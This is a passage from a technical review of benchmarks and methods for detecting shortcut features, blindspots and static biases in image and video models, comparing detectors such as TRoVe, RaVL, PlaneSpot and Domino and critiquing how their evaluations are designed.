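Varma and colleagues used the same 171 settings to test the parts of RaVL's ranking. They first ranked clusters by differences in accuracy alone, then added the weight that favours differences based on more pictures, and finally added the influence score.

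| Ranking | Precision@10, threshold 10 | Precision@10, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | 21.2% | 55.0% |
| With the weight for sample size | 40.9% | 66.7% |
| With the weight and the influence score (RaVL) | 46.0% | 83.3% |

For weaker biases, most of the improvement came from the weight, which TRoVe's error contribution score lacks. This weakness may not show up in tests on the synthetic videos, because their frames vary so little that large clusters form easily.

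Varma and colleagues also gave every detector in the RaVL comparison COCO's hand-drawn boxes as the regions to rank. Using the same boxes for every method made the comparison fair in that respect, but developers usually don't have such boxes. On an ordinary dataset, RaVL would have to find the regions itself, and the scores would probably be lower if those regions were less accurate.

The boxes also keep many unlabelled failures out of the test. COCO has boxes for people and cups but not for wallpaper or shadows, so a detector that ranks boxes cannot report wallpaper even if the model relies on it. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the test doesn't show whether the detector would find such features. The test also leaves out features that affect the whole picture, such as brightness, which RaVL is not designed to find, and it has no equivalent of the red backgrounds in the video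 testbed.

### Features that accompany the labelled one

Photographs of people on couches may also contain more cups, phones and blankets than photographs of empty couches. By selecting pictures with people, researchers select these objects too, and a model can learn to rely on any of them. The annotation is then "person" even though the model is partly relying on something else.

Researchers who use Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds on land and water, usually treat the background as the shortcut and record two failures: land birds on water and water birds on land. Konforti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on this dataset. These models first predict a list of named features, then choose the class from those predictions, so researchers can trace an error to particular features.

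The errors on one group of land birds were traced to a wrong prediction about "medium size". About 94% of the images with that label show water birds, so size is a strong clue to the class. The model also classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone cannot explain the errors. An ordinary network might use other features. But if it relied on size, a detector that returned medium-sized birds on all kinds of background would find a real cause of errors but match neither recorded failure well.

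In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) studied four collections of photographs with gender labels. They balanced the numbers of women and men, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and then trained classifiers to predict the label from one kind of information at a time.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy across the four collections |
|---|---|
| A list of the objects in the picture | 70.6–81.3% |
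| The background, with the person blacked out | 58.3–66.3% |
| Colours, from a picture reduced to 8 by 8 pixels | 56.3–68.0% |
| Brightness, at the same resolution | 49.9–60.1% |

The objects around the women clearly still differed from those around the men after the two groups were balanced. Hirota and colleagues then altered these features to see whether measurements of gender bias changed. They asked generative models questions such as whether the person in the picture was selfish, and measured bias as the difference between how often a model answered "yes" for men and for women. Slightly blurring the background changed this difference by 166% for LLaVA-OneVision on one collection.

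That percentage makes the increase seem larger than it is, since the difference rose only from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Still, changes in brightness, which is only weakly related to gender, generally had much smaller effects than changes to objects or backgrounds. People who checked a sample of the altered pictures agreed with the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time, so the changes had not hidden the person's gender.

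The same problem could affect the CelebA settings in the Domino testbed. Suppose the annotation lists blond men as the group a model fails on, but the model relies on dark suits, which are more common among the men. A detector that returns blond men, with or without suits, gets full marks despite missing the feature the model uses. Another detector that returns blond people in dark suits has found that feature, but it loses marks for every woman it returns.

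Hirota and colleagues think building a collection free of such accompanying features is infeasible, because many are almost impossible to label. They recommend reporting how much each bias score changes when the surroundings change. A similar check would be useful for testbeds. In the couch example, researchers could blur the people and see whether the two accuracy gaps disappear. If the gaps remain, the model probably relies on something else as well, and the annotation is incomplete.

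Artificial features largely avoid this problem. If researchers paste a red rectangle onto randomly chosen pictures of digits, the rectangle is the only systematic difference between the pictures with and without it, so any consistent difference in accuracy is due to the rectangle. But the model may still have other faults, as the misread 3s show.

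## Test sets in which every model failure is known

In *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generated every image from a list of features to avoid the problem of unlabelled failures. This workshop paper was the first version of the study that introduced PlaneSpot and SpotCheck. The longer version, revised in 2023, repeats the main experiments on photographs.

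SpotCheck takes its basic idea from *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), in which Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar trained models on artificial images so they would know what each model relied on. They used these models to test saliency methods, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction.

### Pictures drawn from a list

The SpotCheck models classify pictures by whether they contain a square. The picture may also contain a rectangle, a circle or some text. Every feature has two possible values. The background is white or grey, and plain or speckled. Objects are present or absent, normal or small, blue or orange, solid or striped, and there can be one square or two. In each dataset, six to eight of these features vary at random and the rest stay fixed.

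A blindspot is a combination of five to seven feature values, for example a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text. Plumb and colleagues planted each blindspot by giving the wrong label to every training picture with that combination and the right label to all the others. They then trained a small image classifier on these pictures. The test pictures all have correct labels, so the model should fail on the blindspot and do well on the rest.

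Eight features with two values each allow only 256 combinations, so researchers can check that a model fails on the planted blindspots and on nothing else. A reported group that matches none of the blindspots is then a false discovery. However, SpotCheck places objects at random, and the only position it records is whether the square is above or below the middle of the picture. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from the eight features if a model did badly whenever a circle was close to the square.

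### Why the researchers used wrong labels

Developers are unlikely to mislabel every example of a group by accident, so Plumb and colleagues also tried less artificial methods on 50 separate configurations.

| Treatment of the blindspot's training pictures | Configurations in which the model learned the planted blindspots |
|---|---|
| Wrong label on all of them | 100% |
| Wrong label on about half | 72% |
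| Wrong label on about 30% | 10% |
| Left out of the training data | 0% |

The models recognised squares even in kinds of picture they had never seen during training, probably because these pictures differ little from the rest. SpotCheck therefore can't easily test for failures on rare groups, such as the tractors in the Domino testbed.

Wrong labels also produce a different kind of fault from a shortcut. In the synthetic videos, the labels are correct and red is merely correlated with one direction. A SpotCheck model has correctly learned its training labels, under which a square in certain surroundings does not count as a square. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots planted this way resemble those that arise naturally. Their results are mainly evidence about how well detectors group errors, which a shortcut detector also has to do.

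### Results for 100 configurations

The comparison includes PlaneSpot, Domino and two detectors from 2021, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight looks for regions of the audited model's vector space where examples with high loss lie close together. Barlow takes its vectors from a separate image network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, and sorts them with a decision tree. Each detector received the test pictures that contain squares and could return up to ten groups. The thresholds for precision and recall were both 0.8.

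| Detector | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |

PlaneSpot found the most blindspots and made the fewest false discoveries. The false discovery rates are all low, but they exclude models on which a detector found nothing. They also exclude groups ranked below those the detector needed to reach its discovery rate, so a developer who read all ten groups might find many more false ones.

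Plumb and colleagues also traced where the pictures from each missed blindspot had gone. The table gives the average percentage in each place.

| Detector | In a group that belongs to the blindspot | In a group that merges blindspots | In an impure group | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 15 | 39 | 44 | 2 |
| Spotlight | 46 | 33 | 4 | 13 |
| Domino | 38 | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| PlaneSpot | 0 | 57 | 42 | 0 |

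Spotlight had usually found part of each blindspot it missed, while PlaneSpot had found no part of those it missed. Lowering only the recall threshold would therefore raise the scores of Spotlight and Domino but hardly change PlaneSpot's, so PlaneSpot's lead depends partly on the choice of 0.8 as the threshold. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a newer detector, notes that recall is sensitive to the matching rule and that earlier studies relied mainly on Precision@K.

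### Several blindspots in one model

Every detector's discovery rate fell and false discoveries became more common as the number of blindspots in a model rose from one to three. Much of this happened because the detectors merged blindspots. From a third to more than half of the pictures in missed blindspots ended up in groups that combined several blindspots.

The cause seems to be how detectors form groups, since the vectors often separate the blindspots. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten configurations in which merging accounted for at least half of the missed pictures. In eight of the ten, a person could easily see that the blindspots were separate.

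However, some of the decline could come from SpotCheck's rule against ambiguous annotations rather than from the number of blindspots. Under this rule, each additional blindspot can vary less, so sets of three are less diverse than sets of two.

Detectors also appear to produce overly broad groups on images other than drawn shapes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compares the top group from each of three detectors, including Domino and Spotlight, with the worst groups definable from a fixed list of attributes, and reports low overlap. Domino's top group contained 64% of the objects the model had failed to detect, which is probably too broad to help a developer decide what to fix.

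Each model in the Domino testbed and each of the 101 video models of Varma and colleagues has only one planted fault, so neither set can show whether a detector merges separate faults. A detector could do very well on both and still treat a tree bias and a swimming-pool bias in one model as a single bias.

If a detector misses one of several faults, repairing the others can also make the missed one worse. Plumb and colleagues cite two studies by Zhiheng Li and others in which fixing one blindspot often made the model worse on others. *HiBug2* (2025), by contrast, repaired a classifier's errors on white, sitting teddy bears using 20 extra pictures, and concluded that such a repair may also help with related groups of errors. Both outcomes are plausible, because two failures with a common cause should improve together, while a model that can no longer rely on one shortcut may rely more on another.

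### Specific blindspots and awkward features

All the detectors except Spotlight were worse at finding blindspots defined by more features. But each extra feature also makes a blindspot about half as large. If one of the features is the presence of a square, a blindspot with five features covers about one in 16 of the pictures with squares, and a blindspot with seven covers about one in 64. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the detectors did worse because the blindspots had more features or because they contained fewer pictures.

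Every detector also did worse when the blindspot depended on whether the square was in the top half of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the audited model's own vectors, were less affected by the kind of feature than Domino and Barlow, which use vectors from another network. This makes sense because a model that has learned to fail on high squares must represent their height, while an outside network may barely encode it.

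### Tuning on known answers

Each detector has at least one setting that the user must choose. Plumb and colleagues chose these settings by running the detectors on 20 extra configurations and comparing the results with the known blindspots.

| Detector | Setting | Worst discovery rate (20) | Best discovery rate (20) | Discovery rate in the main test (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the decision tree, 3 to 12 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
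| Spotlight | Minimum weight of a group, 0.005 to 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Domino | γ, the influence of labels and predictions, 5 to 20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PlaneSpot | w, the influence of the model's confidence, 0 to 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

All four detectors scored five to nine points lower in the main test than in tuning. This is a common result of picking the best of several settings on a small sample, although the 20 tuning configurations may also have been slightly easier.

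The larger problem is that someone with an ordinary model has no known blindspots to tune on. A Spotlight user who chose a minimum weight of 0.04 instead of 0.02 would find 48% of the blindspots instead of 88%. The average discovery rate can also mislead, because minimum weights of 0.01 and 0.02 had the same rate in tuning but differed in how well they found blindspots with five, six or seven features. A model with several blindspots may therefore have no single best setting.

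*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes two measures for a similar problem in training methods that reduce bias. The first, the "price of unawareness", is the worst-case loss in performance from choosing settings without group labels. The second is average performance over many settings. A simple average over the settings in the SpotCheck tuning results gives discovery rates of 0.82 for PlaneSpot, 0.68 for Spotlight, 0.63 for Domino and 0.32 for Barlow. The order is the same as in the main test, so PlaneSpot's lead does not seem to depend on careful tuning, though the averages depend on which settings the researchers tried.

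Users can sometimes tune a detector using attributes already recorded in their data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. As they increased γ, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups grew, but the groups eventually became less pure, meaning their members shared fewer recorded attributes. They chose the value just before purity dropped sharply, which was 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin lesions. So a value that works on one kind of image may be far from the best for another. Choosing γ this way also requires some recorded attributes, and may favour groups that match them over groups that nobody thought to record.

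### The repeat on photographs

To see whether the SpotCheck findings apply to real pictures, Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers on COCO photographs to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. They again used wrong labels to plant one to three blindspots in each model. The less specific blindspots covered a single kind of object, such as zebras, while the more specific ones also depended on whether a second object was present, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack.

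They lowered both thresholds to 0.5 because blindspots are harder to find in photographs. They did not calculate false discovery rates because a classifier trained on photographs may have faults that nobody planted. Bissoto and colleagues saw a possible example in chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. One of the groups Domino returned did not match any of the four combinations of marks, either in its contents or in the model's accuracy on it.

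A smaller test used OpenImages, another collection of photographs, and classifiers that distinguish birds from other animals. The blindspots were kinds of bird, such as chickens, and a detector needed a recall of only 0.3. The table compares the discovery rates.

| Detector | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
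| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Every detector did much worse on COCO than on SpotCheck despite the looser thresholds. The scores on OpenImages were higher, but the test was more lenient and all its blindspots were of the less specific kind.

Spotlight was 15 points ahead of Domino on drawn shapes but 24 points behind it on COCO. Plumb and colleagues suspected that the reversal came from Domino's use of CLIP, which was trained on web pictures that are more like COCO photographs than drawn squares. When they gave Domino the audited model's vectors instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's.

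This explains why Domino did poorly on the shapes, but not why Spotlight did so badly on the photographs. PlaneSpot also uses the audited model's vectors, yet it scored highest on COCO. Something else about Spotlight must therefore work less well on photographs, perhaps the way it searches for groups or a minimum weight that suited the shapes.

### Blindspots that the models did not learn

Wrong training labels always produced the planted blindspots on drawn shapes, but not always on photographs. Plumb and colleagues counted a blindspot as learned if the model recognised the target at least 20 percentage points less often inside the blindspot than outside it. They kept only the configurations in which the model had learned every planted blindspot, which left 65 of 90.

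| Blindspots planted in the model | Configurations kept, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 19 |

The requirement that every blindspot succeed is enough to explain most of this decline. If each blindspot independently had the 87% chance of success seen in the first row, about 23 configurations with two blindspots and 20 with three would pass.

The failures were not random, though. To fail on elephants with people, a model has to treat them differently from elephants alone, which were labeled correctly. In a later set of 60 configurations with one specific blindspot each, 12 failed, even though the main object in each had worked as a blindspot by itself. Among the original 90 configurations, specific blindspots made up 54% of the successful blindspots in models with one blindspot, 47% in models with two and 40% in models with three. The kept configurations contain only 26, 40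 and 57 blindspots, so part of this trend could be chance, but the imbalance distorts comparisons whatever its cause.

Suppose a detector finds 60% of the less specific blindspots and 30% of the more specific ones, regardless of how many a model has. If 54% of the blindspots are more specific, its average is 0.54 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.44. If 40% are, its average is 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.48. The detector would appear to improve as models acquired more blindspots, but only because the blindspots had become easier to find. This change in the mix would also hide a real decline of four points.

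Plumb and colleagues dealt with this confounding by building new sets of configurations in which only one factor varied. To study the number of blindspots, they used only less specific blindspots, chosen from 22 kinds of object that had each worked as a single blindspot. This gave 22 models with one blindspot, 30 with two and 30 with three. To study specificity, they used models with a single blindspot, which was more specific in 48 models and less specific in 22.

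As with SpotCheck, discovery rates generally fell as the number of blindspots rose, and every detector did worse on the more specific blindspots. Of the two best detectors, Domino did better on models with a single, less specific blindspot, but PlaneSpot did better on models with several. Testing only models with one simple blindspot would therefore have ranked Domino above PlaneSpot.

The new sets remove the imbalance, but they test detectors only on blindspots that models learn readily, which may also be easier to detect. A similar selection affects the video testbed, where most of the remaining models have very strong correlations.

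The 20-point check can also pass a blindspot that the model has learned only in part. For example, a model might fail on herds of zebras but recognise single ones. Its average over all zebras may be low enough to pass, and the annotation would read "zebras". A detector that returned only the herds would be correct, but its recall might be too low for it to get credit.

### Trends and absolute scores

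A further experiment gives some reason to trust comparisons made on synthetic data. Plumb and colleagues replaced scvis, the program that produces PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, with principal component analysis, a simpler method. The discovery rate fell from 0.85 to 0.70 on a separate set of SpotCheck configurations, which use drawn shapes, and from 0.48 to 0.33 on COCO, which uses photographs. With t-SNE, another mapping method that keeps similar items close together, PlaneSpot did about as well as with scvis on both. A developer choosing between these methods would have made the same choice using either dataset.

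The two sets of experiments agree, but in both the researchers trained the same kind of classifier and planted blindspots by using wrong labels. The trends held for different images, but the researchers did not test whether they also hold when failures arise in another way, such as from a correlation in correctly labelled data.

Absolute scores did not carry over to COCO, where PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell by 40 points and Spotlight's by 65. TRoVe's near-perfect precision on videos of a moving circle is therefore a poor predictor of how often it would find a bias in real videos. Its lead over the other detectors is more likely to hold, but Spotlight and Domino swapped ranks, which is a reason to check that lead on real videos too.

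## Checks on released video models

A released model comes without ground-truth annotations of its shortcuts, but researchers can learn something about what it relies on by altering the video and seeing whether the answer changes. Most such tests give one figure for the whole model, such as its loss of accuracy on new backgrounds. But scoring a detector requires a specific static feature, the wrong answer it leads to, and frames known to contain that feature.

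### Replacing the background and stopping the motion

Li and colleagues built two test sets from ordinary action videos. For SCUBA, they cut out the people and placed them in front of an unrelated still image, such as a photograph of a different place or a pattern of wavy stripes. This keeps the movement but removes the original scene. For SCUFO, they took one frame from each SCUBA video and repeated it, which leaves only static clues in the foreground, such as clothing and equipment. A model that relies on movement should do well on SCUBA and badly on SCUFO.

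For a third set, Li and colleagues pasted a motionless person from another video into every frame of a SCUBA video, so the moving person performs one action while the still person suggests another. The table gives the accuracy of Swin-T, a video classifier they trained on Kinetics400 in three ways.

| Training | Ordinary videos | SCUBA | SCUFO | Conflicting person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
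| FAME (swaps backgrounds during training) | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| StillMix (blends in misleading still frames) | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 30.8% |

With standard training, accuracy fell by 32 points on the new backgrounds. Imperfect cut-outs may explain some of this, although paid volunteers confirmed that the moving parts showed the labelled action in 85% of the Kinetics400 SCUBA videos. Their task was easier than the model's, since they only had to say whether a given label fitted.

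All three versions are equally accurate on ordinary videos, so a standard test would not distinguish them. FAME raised accuracy on SCUBA but also on the frozen SCUFO videos, which suggests that the model had partly switched from relying on scenery to clothes and equipment. StillMix, the team's own method, greatly reduced accuracy on the frozen videos.

SCUFO freezes frames, as TRoVe's static bias score does, but it counts correct answers, while the static bias score tracks the wrong answer. Neither SCUBA nor SCUFO identifies the feature responsible for the bias. The third set comes closer because every video contains a known decoy, a person who stays still. However, the published figure is the model's accuracy on the moving person's action, not how often it names the still person's action.

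### Hiding the person or the scene

Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (*Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, 2025) fine-tuned two video versions of CLIP and tested them on videos with either the people or everything else covered in a flat colour. On the 200 Kinetics400 classes used for fine-tuning, ViFi-CLIP was 68.9% accurate on ordinary videos, 50.3% with the people hidden and 12.1% with only the people visible.

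The last figure probably understates how much the model can learn from people. When Fukuzawa and colleagues hid the background in half of the training videos, accuracy with only the people visible rose to 26.1%, while accuracy with the people hidden barely changed (49.2%). Some of the original difficulty must therefore have come from the unfamiliar flat backgrounds. The model also still used the scenery when it was visible.

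In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) removed people from videos more naturally, by filling the gap with plausible background. They tested TimeSformer, another video classifier, on 32 Kinetics400 classes that human viewers find harder to recognise when the frames are out of order. TimeSformer was 80.9% accurate on the ordinary videos. It kept 77% of that accuracy when the people were removed (about 62% of actions recognised) and 23% when only the people were visible. A model can therefore recognise an action from the background even when human viewers rely on the order of events.

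These experiments measure only overall reliance on the background, so they cannot show whether a detector is right to report "trees" or "swimming pool".

### Background swaps as labelled biases

Swapping backgrounds between videos avoids blank areas and gives each video a known wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used videos in which a person performing one action appears in the scene of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. With five choices, the image model CLIP ViT-B/32, given only the middle frame, chose the person's action for 29% of the videos and the action that matched the scene for 54%. For InternVL3-78B, a generative model, the figures were 46% and 48%.

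They also gave CLIP all 400 labels and broke down the results by scene. The table lists the five scenes that misled it most often and two that never did.

| Action that the scene comes from | CLIP names the scene's action | CLIP names the person's action |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting weather forecast | 89.1% | 3.6% |
| Decorating the Christmas tree | 75.4% | 4.6% |
| Cutting pineapple | 70.4% | 0.0% |
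| Ice skating | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning toilet | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| Playing clarinet | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Dancing ballet | 0.0% | 10.9% |

This test comes closest, of those described here, to giving labelled biases for a named model. It identifies a kind of scene and the wrong answer it leads to, and the researchers know the scene is present in every frame because they inserted it themselves. The test does not show which part of the scene matters, so CLIP might be responding to the weather map, the studio lighting or both. Judging from the percentages, there were also probably only about 50 videos per scene.

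The results could be used to test a detector on a released model. Varma and colleagues also ran TRoVe on CLIP ViT-B/32, and it returned 195 suspected biases, which could be checked for weather studios and Christmas trees. Their absence would not necessarily mean that TRoVe had failed, because nearly everyone in front of a weather map in Kinetics400 is presenting a forecast, so the bias may cause hardly any errors there. Using the swapped videos as the audit set would solve this problem. The scoring would also have to account for a difference in labels, because Zhou and colleagues record the class that a scene leads the model to predict, while TRoVe reports the class that loses accuracy.

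For generative models, an annotation would also have to specify the prompt, because the same model can show a stronger or weaker bias depending on how the question is worded. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to consider only the person, it chose the scene's action 4.75 percentage points less often. A prompt found by automated search reduced these errors by up to 9.85 points.

### Removing videos that objects give away

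Researchers can remove videos that are easy to classify from static content, rather than altering them. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) provides splits filtered this way for 12 datasets. A vision-language model described eight frames from each video, and a language model reduced the descriptions to lists of objects. For the action datasets, the team trained nine classifiers to predict the action from the lists alone, one for each combination of three samples of the training data and three prompts. They removed a video only if all nine classified it correctly.

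This removed 73% of the test videos from the older action dataset UCF101, 55% from Kinetics400 and 7% from Something-Something V2. People checked 761 of the objects listed in the descriptions and could see 87.6% of them in the frames.

Shvetsova and colleagues tested 30 video models on the original and reduced datasets. On Kinetics400, the action models typically lost 13 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. One model scored 85.0% on the full dataset and 71.9% on the remaining videos, which implies about 96% on those removed.

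Such a drop overstates reliance on objects if the removed videos are also easier in other ways, such as being better lit or showing the action more clearly. The size of the drop also depends on a model's overall accuracy, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to drop. This may partly explain why larger action models appeared less biased, whereas in text-to-video retrieval the larger models tended to have larger drops.

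The splits indicate how much a model benefits from videos with telltale objects, but not which objects it uses. The object lists could still be useful for testing detectors, since they provide labels for many frames that would otherwise have none. Researchers would still have to determine which of those objects mislead a particular model.

### Shortcuts in generative models

The generative models that now lead video benchmarks can also use the wording of a question, or expectations about what usually happens, as shortcuts. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), T V, Khosla and colleagues describe REVEAL, a benchmark in which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. They tested 11 models, all older than the leading systems of late 2026. The table gives the results for two of them.

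| Test | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a false claim about the video | 89.6% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Report the order of cooking steps after rearrangement | 94.9% | 69.1% | 16.0% |
| Notice an inserted object, changed colours or other spatial oddity | 93.0% | 91.3% | 56.2% |
| Notice shuffled frames or a missing stretch of time | 97.0% | 30.6% | 2.8% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to static bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected visual oddities about as well as people, but missed most disruptions to the sequence of events. In another test, T V and colleagues split each frame into four partial views and showed them one after another. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, although the four views together contained the whole picture. The models scored at most about 20% at identifying camera movements, compared with 98% for people.

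T V and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from the Qwen models' internal activations whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The classifiers were 73.1% accurate on the vision encoder's output but only 51.4% accurate, close to guessing, on a late layer of the language model. The encoder had represented the direction of time, but the later layers had mostly lost it. A detector that used only the encoder's vectors could therefore misjudge what a generative model relies on, so it would also have to track how a feature affects the final answer.

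REVEAL measures how strongly false claims, familiar sequences and similar influences affect models. These influences are known, but they are not static features such as trees, so REVEAL cannot be used to score a detector of static biases.

The same approach works with changes to the question. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) asked three open models in what order a named character changed outfits in a television episode. When they replaced the name with another character's, the models changed their answers only 4–31% of the time, so the answers mostly did not depend on which character the question named.

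Shin, Kim and Kim (late 2026) also studied how generative models acquire shortcuts. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned seven models on questions about Something-Something V2, after removing those that a model could answer consistently without the video. All seven still learned to answer many more questions from the text alone. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

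| Test questions | Version | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | Original | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Something-Something V2 | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test (not used in fine-tuning) | Original | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test (not used in fine-tuning) | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% |

Shin and colleagues' work provides pairs of models that differ in a measured shortcut. A good detector should detect more reliance on text in the fine-tuned version than in the original. However, Shin and colleagues could not identify which regularities in the wording the model had learned, so there is no named feature for a detector to find. They aimed to prevent the shortcut, and did so by restricting the directions in which fine-tuning could change the model.

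*Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) similarly uses altered inputs. Its method, CLEAR, gives a model the question with no video, then with only a few of the most relevant clips, and compares the model's internal states with those for the full video. The comparison can reveal that a model relies too much on the question or on a few striking moments. The paper does not provide a list of known visual biases for scoring a detector.

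### TRoVe's reports on released models

Varma and colleagues audited six video models on Kinetics400, along with four image models that handle a video by averaging the vectors of its frames. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five.

| Type | Model | Suspected biases |
|---|---|---|
| Video | VideoCLIP-XL | 104 |
| Video | ViCLIP-L | 104 |
| Video | ViCLIP-B | 116 |
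| Video | XCLIP-B/32 | 81 |
| Video | XCLIP-B/16 | 66 |
| Video | XCLIP-L/14 | 36 |
| Image | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 195 |
| Image | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 92 |
| Image | CLIP RN50 | 111 |
| Image | SigLIP | 140 |

The paper attributes both counts, 104 and 116, to ViCLIP-B, but it also reports that the larger ViCLIP model had fewer biases, which implies that 104 is the count for ViCLIP-L. BioViL-T, tested on chest X-rays with two possible labels, had four suspected biases.

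The image models averaged 134.5 reports and the video models 84.5. Varma and colleagues had expected the image models to have more, because those models learned only from still images. But more reports do not necessarily mean more static bias. CLIP ViT-L/14 cannot use the order of frames, yet it had fewer reports than three of the video models. TRoVe also has more to report when a model makes more errors, and Varma and colleagues note that the count depends on the size of the dataset and the number of classes.

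Chance could also produce many reports. Kinetics400 has about 50 validation videos per class, which Varma and colleagues divided between the audit and a later test. Suppose the audit set has 25 videos from a class and the model gets 5 of them wrong. A random group of three of these videos has a 50% chance of containing at least one error, and a single error is enough for the group to reach the error contribution cut-off of 0.1. A random group of ten still has a 30% chance of reaching it. The other cut-off, a static bias score above 0.0025, would exclude very few groups.

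If every such group counted, the lists would be much longer, so Varma and colleagues probably applied a further filter that they do not describe. The simplest way to estimate how many reports to expect by chance would be to shuffle the videos of each class among the clusters and rerun the procedure. They do not mention running this control.

The cut-offs can hide biases too. Varma and colleagues expected few static shortcuts on Something-Something V2, and only 14 were reported there for VideoCLIP-XL. But the model did so badly on this dataset that many classes could not have reached the cut-off. If it recognises only 8% of a class's videos that lack some feature, the feature cannot lower its accuracy by 10 points.

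Static content also helps somewhat on this dataset. Shvetsova and colleagues' classifiers correctly labelled 13.6% of its videos from object lists alone, while guessing among the 174 classes would be right less than 1% of the time. Fukuzawa and colleagues give the example of paper, which is common in videos of tearing something in two and rare in the other classes.

TRoVe's results were consistent when Varma and colleagues moved from Kinetics400 to Kinetics600. It again linked trees to errors on "swinging on something", and ranked this bias first. It also found new biases, including one that linked trampolines to errors on "backflip". The agreement is encouraging, but Kinetics600 includes most of Kinetics400, so the two audits may have used many of the same videos.

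### Checking individual reports

To test a report, a person looked at the cluster and named what its frames had in common. An object-recognition program, OWLv2, then searched for that feature in every video of the affected class. For the X-rays, Varma and colleagues instead used a program that extracts findings from radiologists' written reports. They then compared the model's accuracy on examples with and without the feature. They give results for six of the 511 reports on the seven models.

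| Model | Affected class | Feature | Drop in accuracy | Common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | Sticking tongue out | Baby | 15.4 points | Baby waking up, carrying baby |
| ViCLIP-L | Sticking tongue out | Baby | 27.9 points | Baby waking up |
| ViCLIP-B | Pushing cart | Child with toy | 23.3 points | Crawling baby, crying baby |
| VideoCLIP-XL | Swinging on something | Trees | 16.7 points | Climbing tree |
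| ViCLIP-L | Somersaulting | Swimming pool | 13.5 points | Springboard diving, jumping into pool |
| BioViL-T | Pneumonia improving | Signs of severe pneumonia | 16.7 points | Pneumonia worsening |

The check shows that the named feature accompanies errors and that the cluster is not a mixture of unrelated frames. But the check appears to use the same videos in which TRoVe found the errors. TRoVe selects clusters with large drops in accuracy, so some drop should remain when OWLv2 relabels those videos, even if the original finding was partly luck. The number of videos may also be small. If a class has 25 videos and about half contain trees, two videos could account for a 16.7-point difference.

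In the swimming-pool example, the model may not have been wrong. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a video of someone somersaulting into a pool can also show springboard diving, and they suggest that TRoVe could help find labelling errors. That would be useful, but TRoVe would then be detecting a fault in the labels rather than in the model.

The second part of the check is meant to show that the model relies on the feature. Varma and colleagues froze each frame of the misclassified videos and recorded the model's highest probability for any label. For the trees, this averaged 42.8%, but frames with and without trees differed by only 3 points. They acknowledge this small difference but argue that the model's confidence is still far above the 0.25% expected by chance, which suggests a learned static bias.

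This reply is weak because the highest of 400 probabilities can never be below 0.25%, and the frames without trees exceeded that minimum by nearly as much as the frames with trees. With the two X-ray labels, the highest probability is always at least 50%. The results show that VideoCLIP-XL often gives a confident answer to a still frame, but they don't show that trees are the reason.

The wrong answers are better evidence, because poor views of swinging alone would not explain why the model chose "climbing tree" in particular. The same is true of babies and "baby waking up". A more direct test would be to edit the trees out of the swinging videos, or add trees to videos that have none, and see whether the probability of "climbing tree" changes.

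### Whether better accuracy confirms a bias

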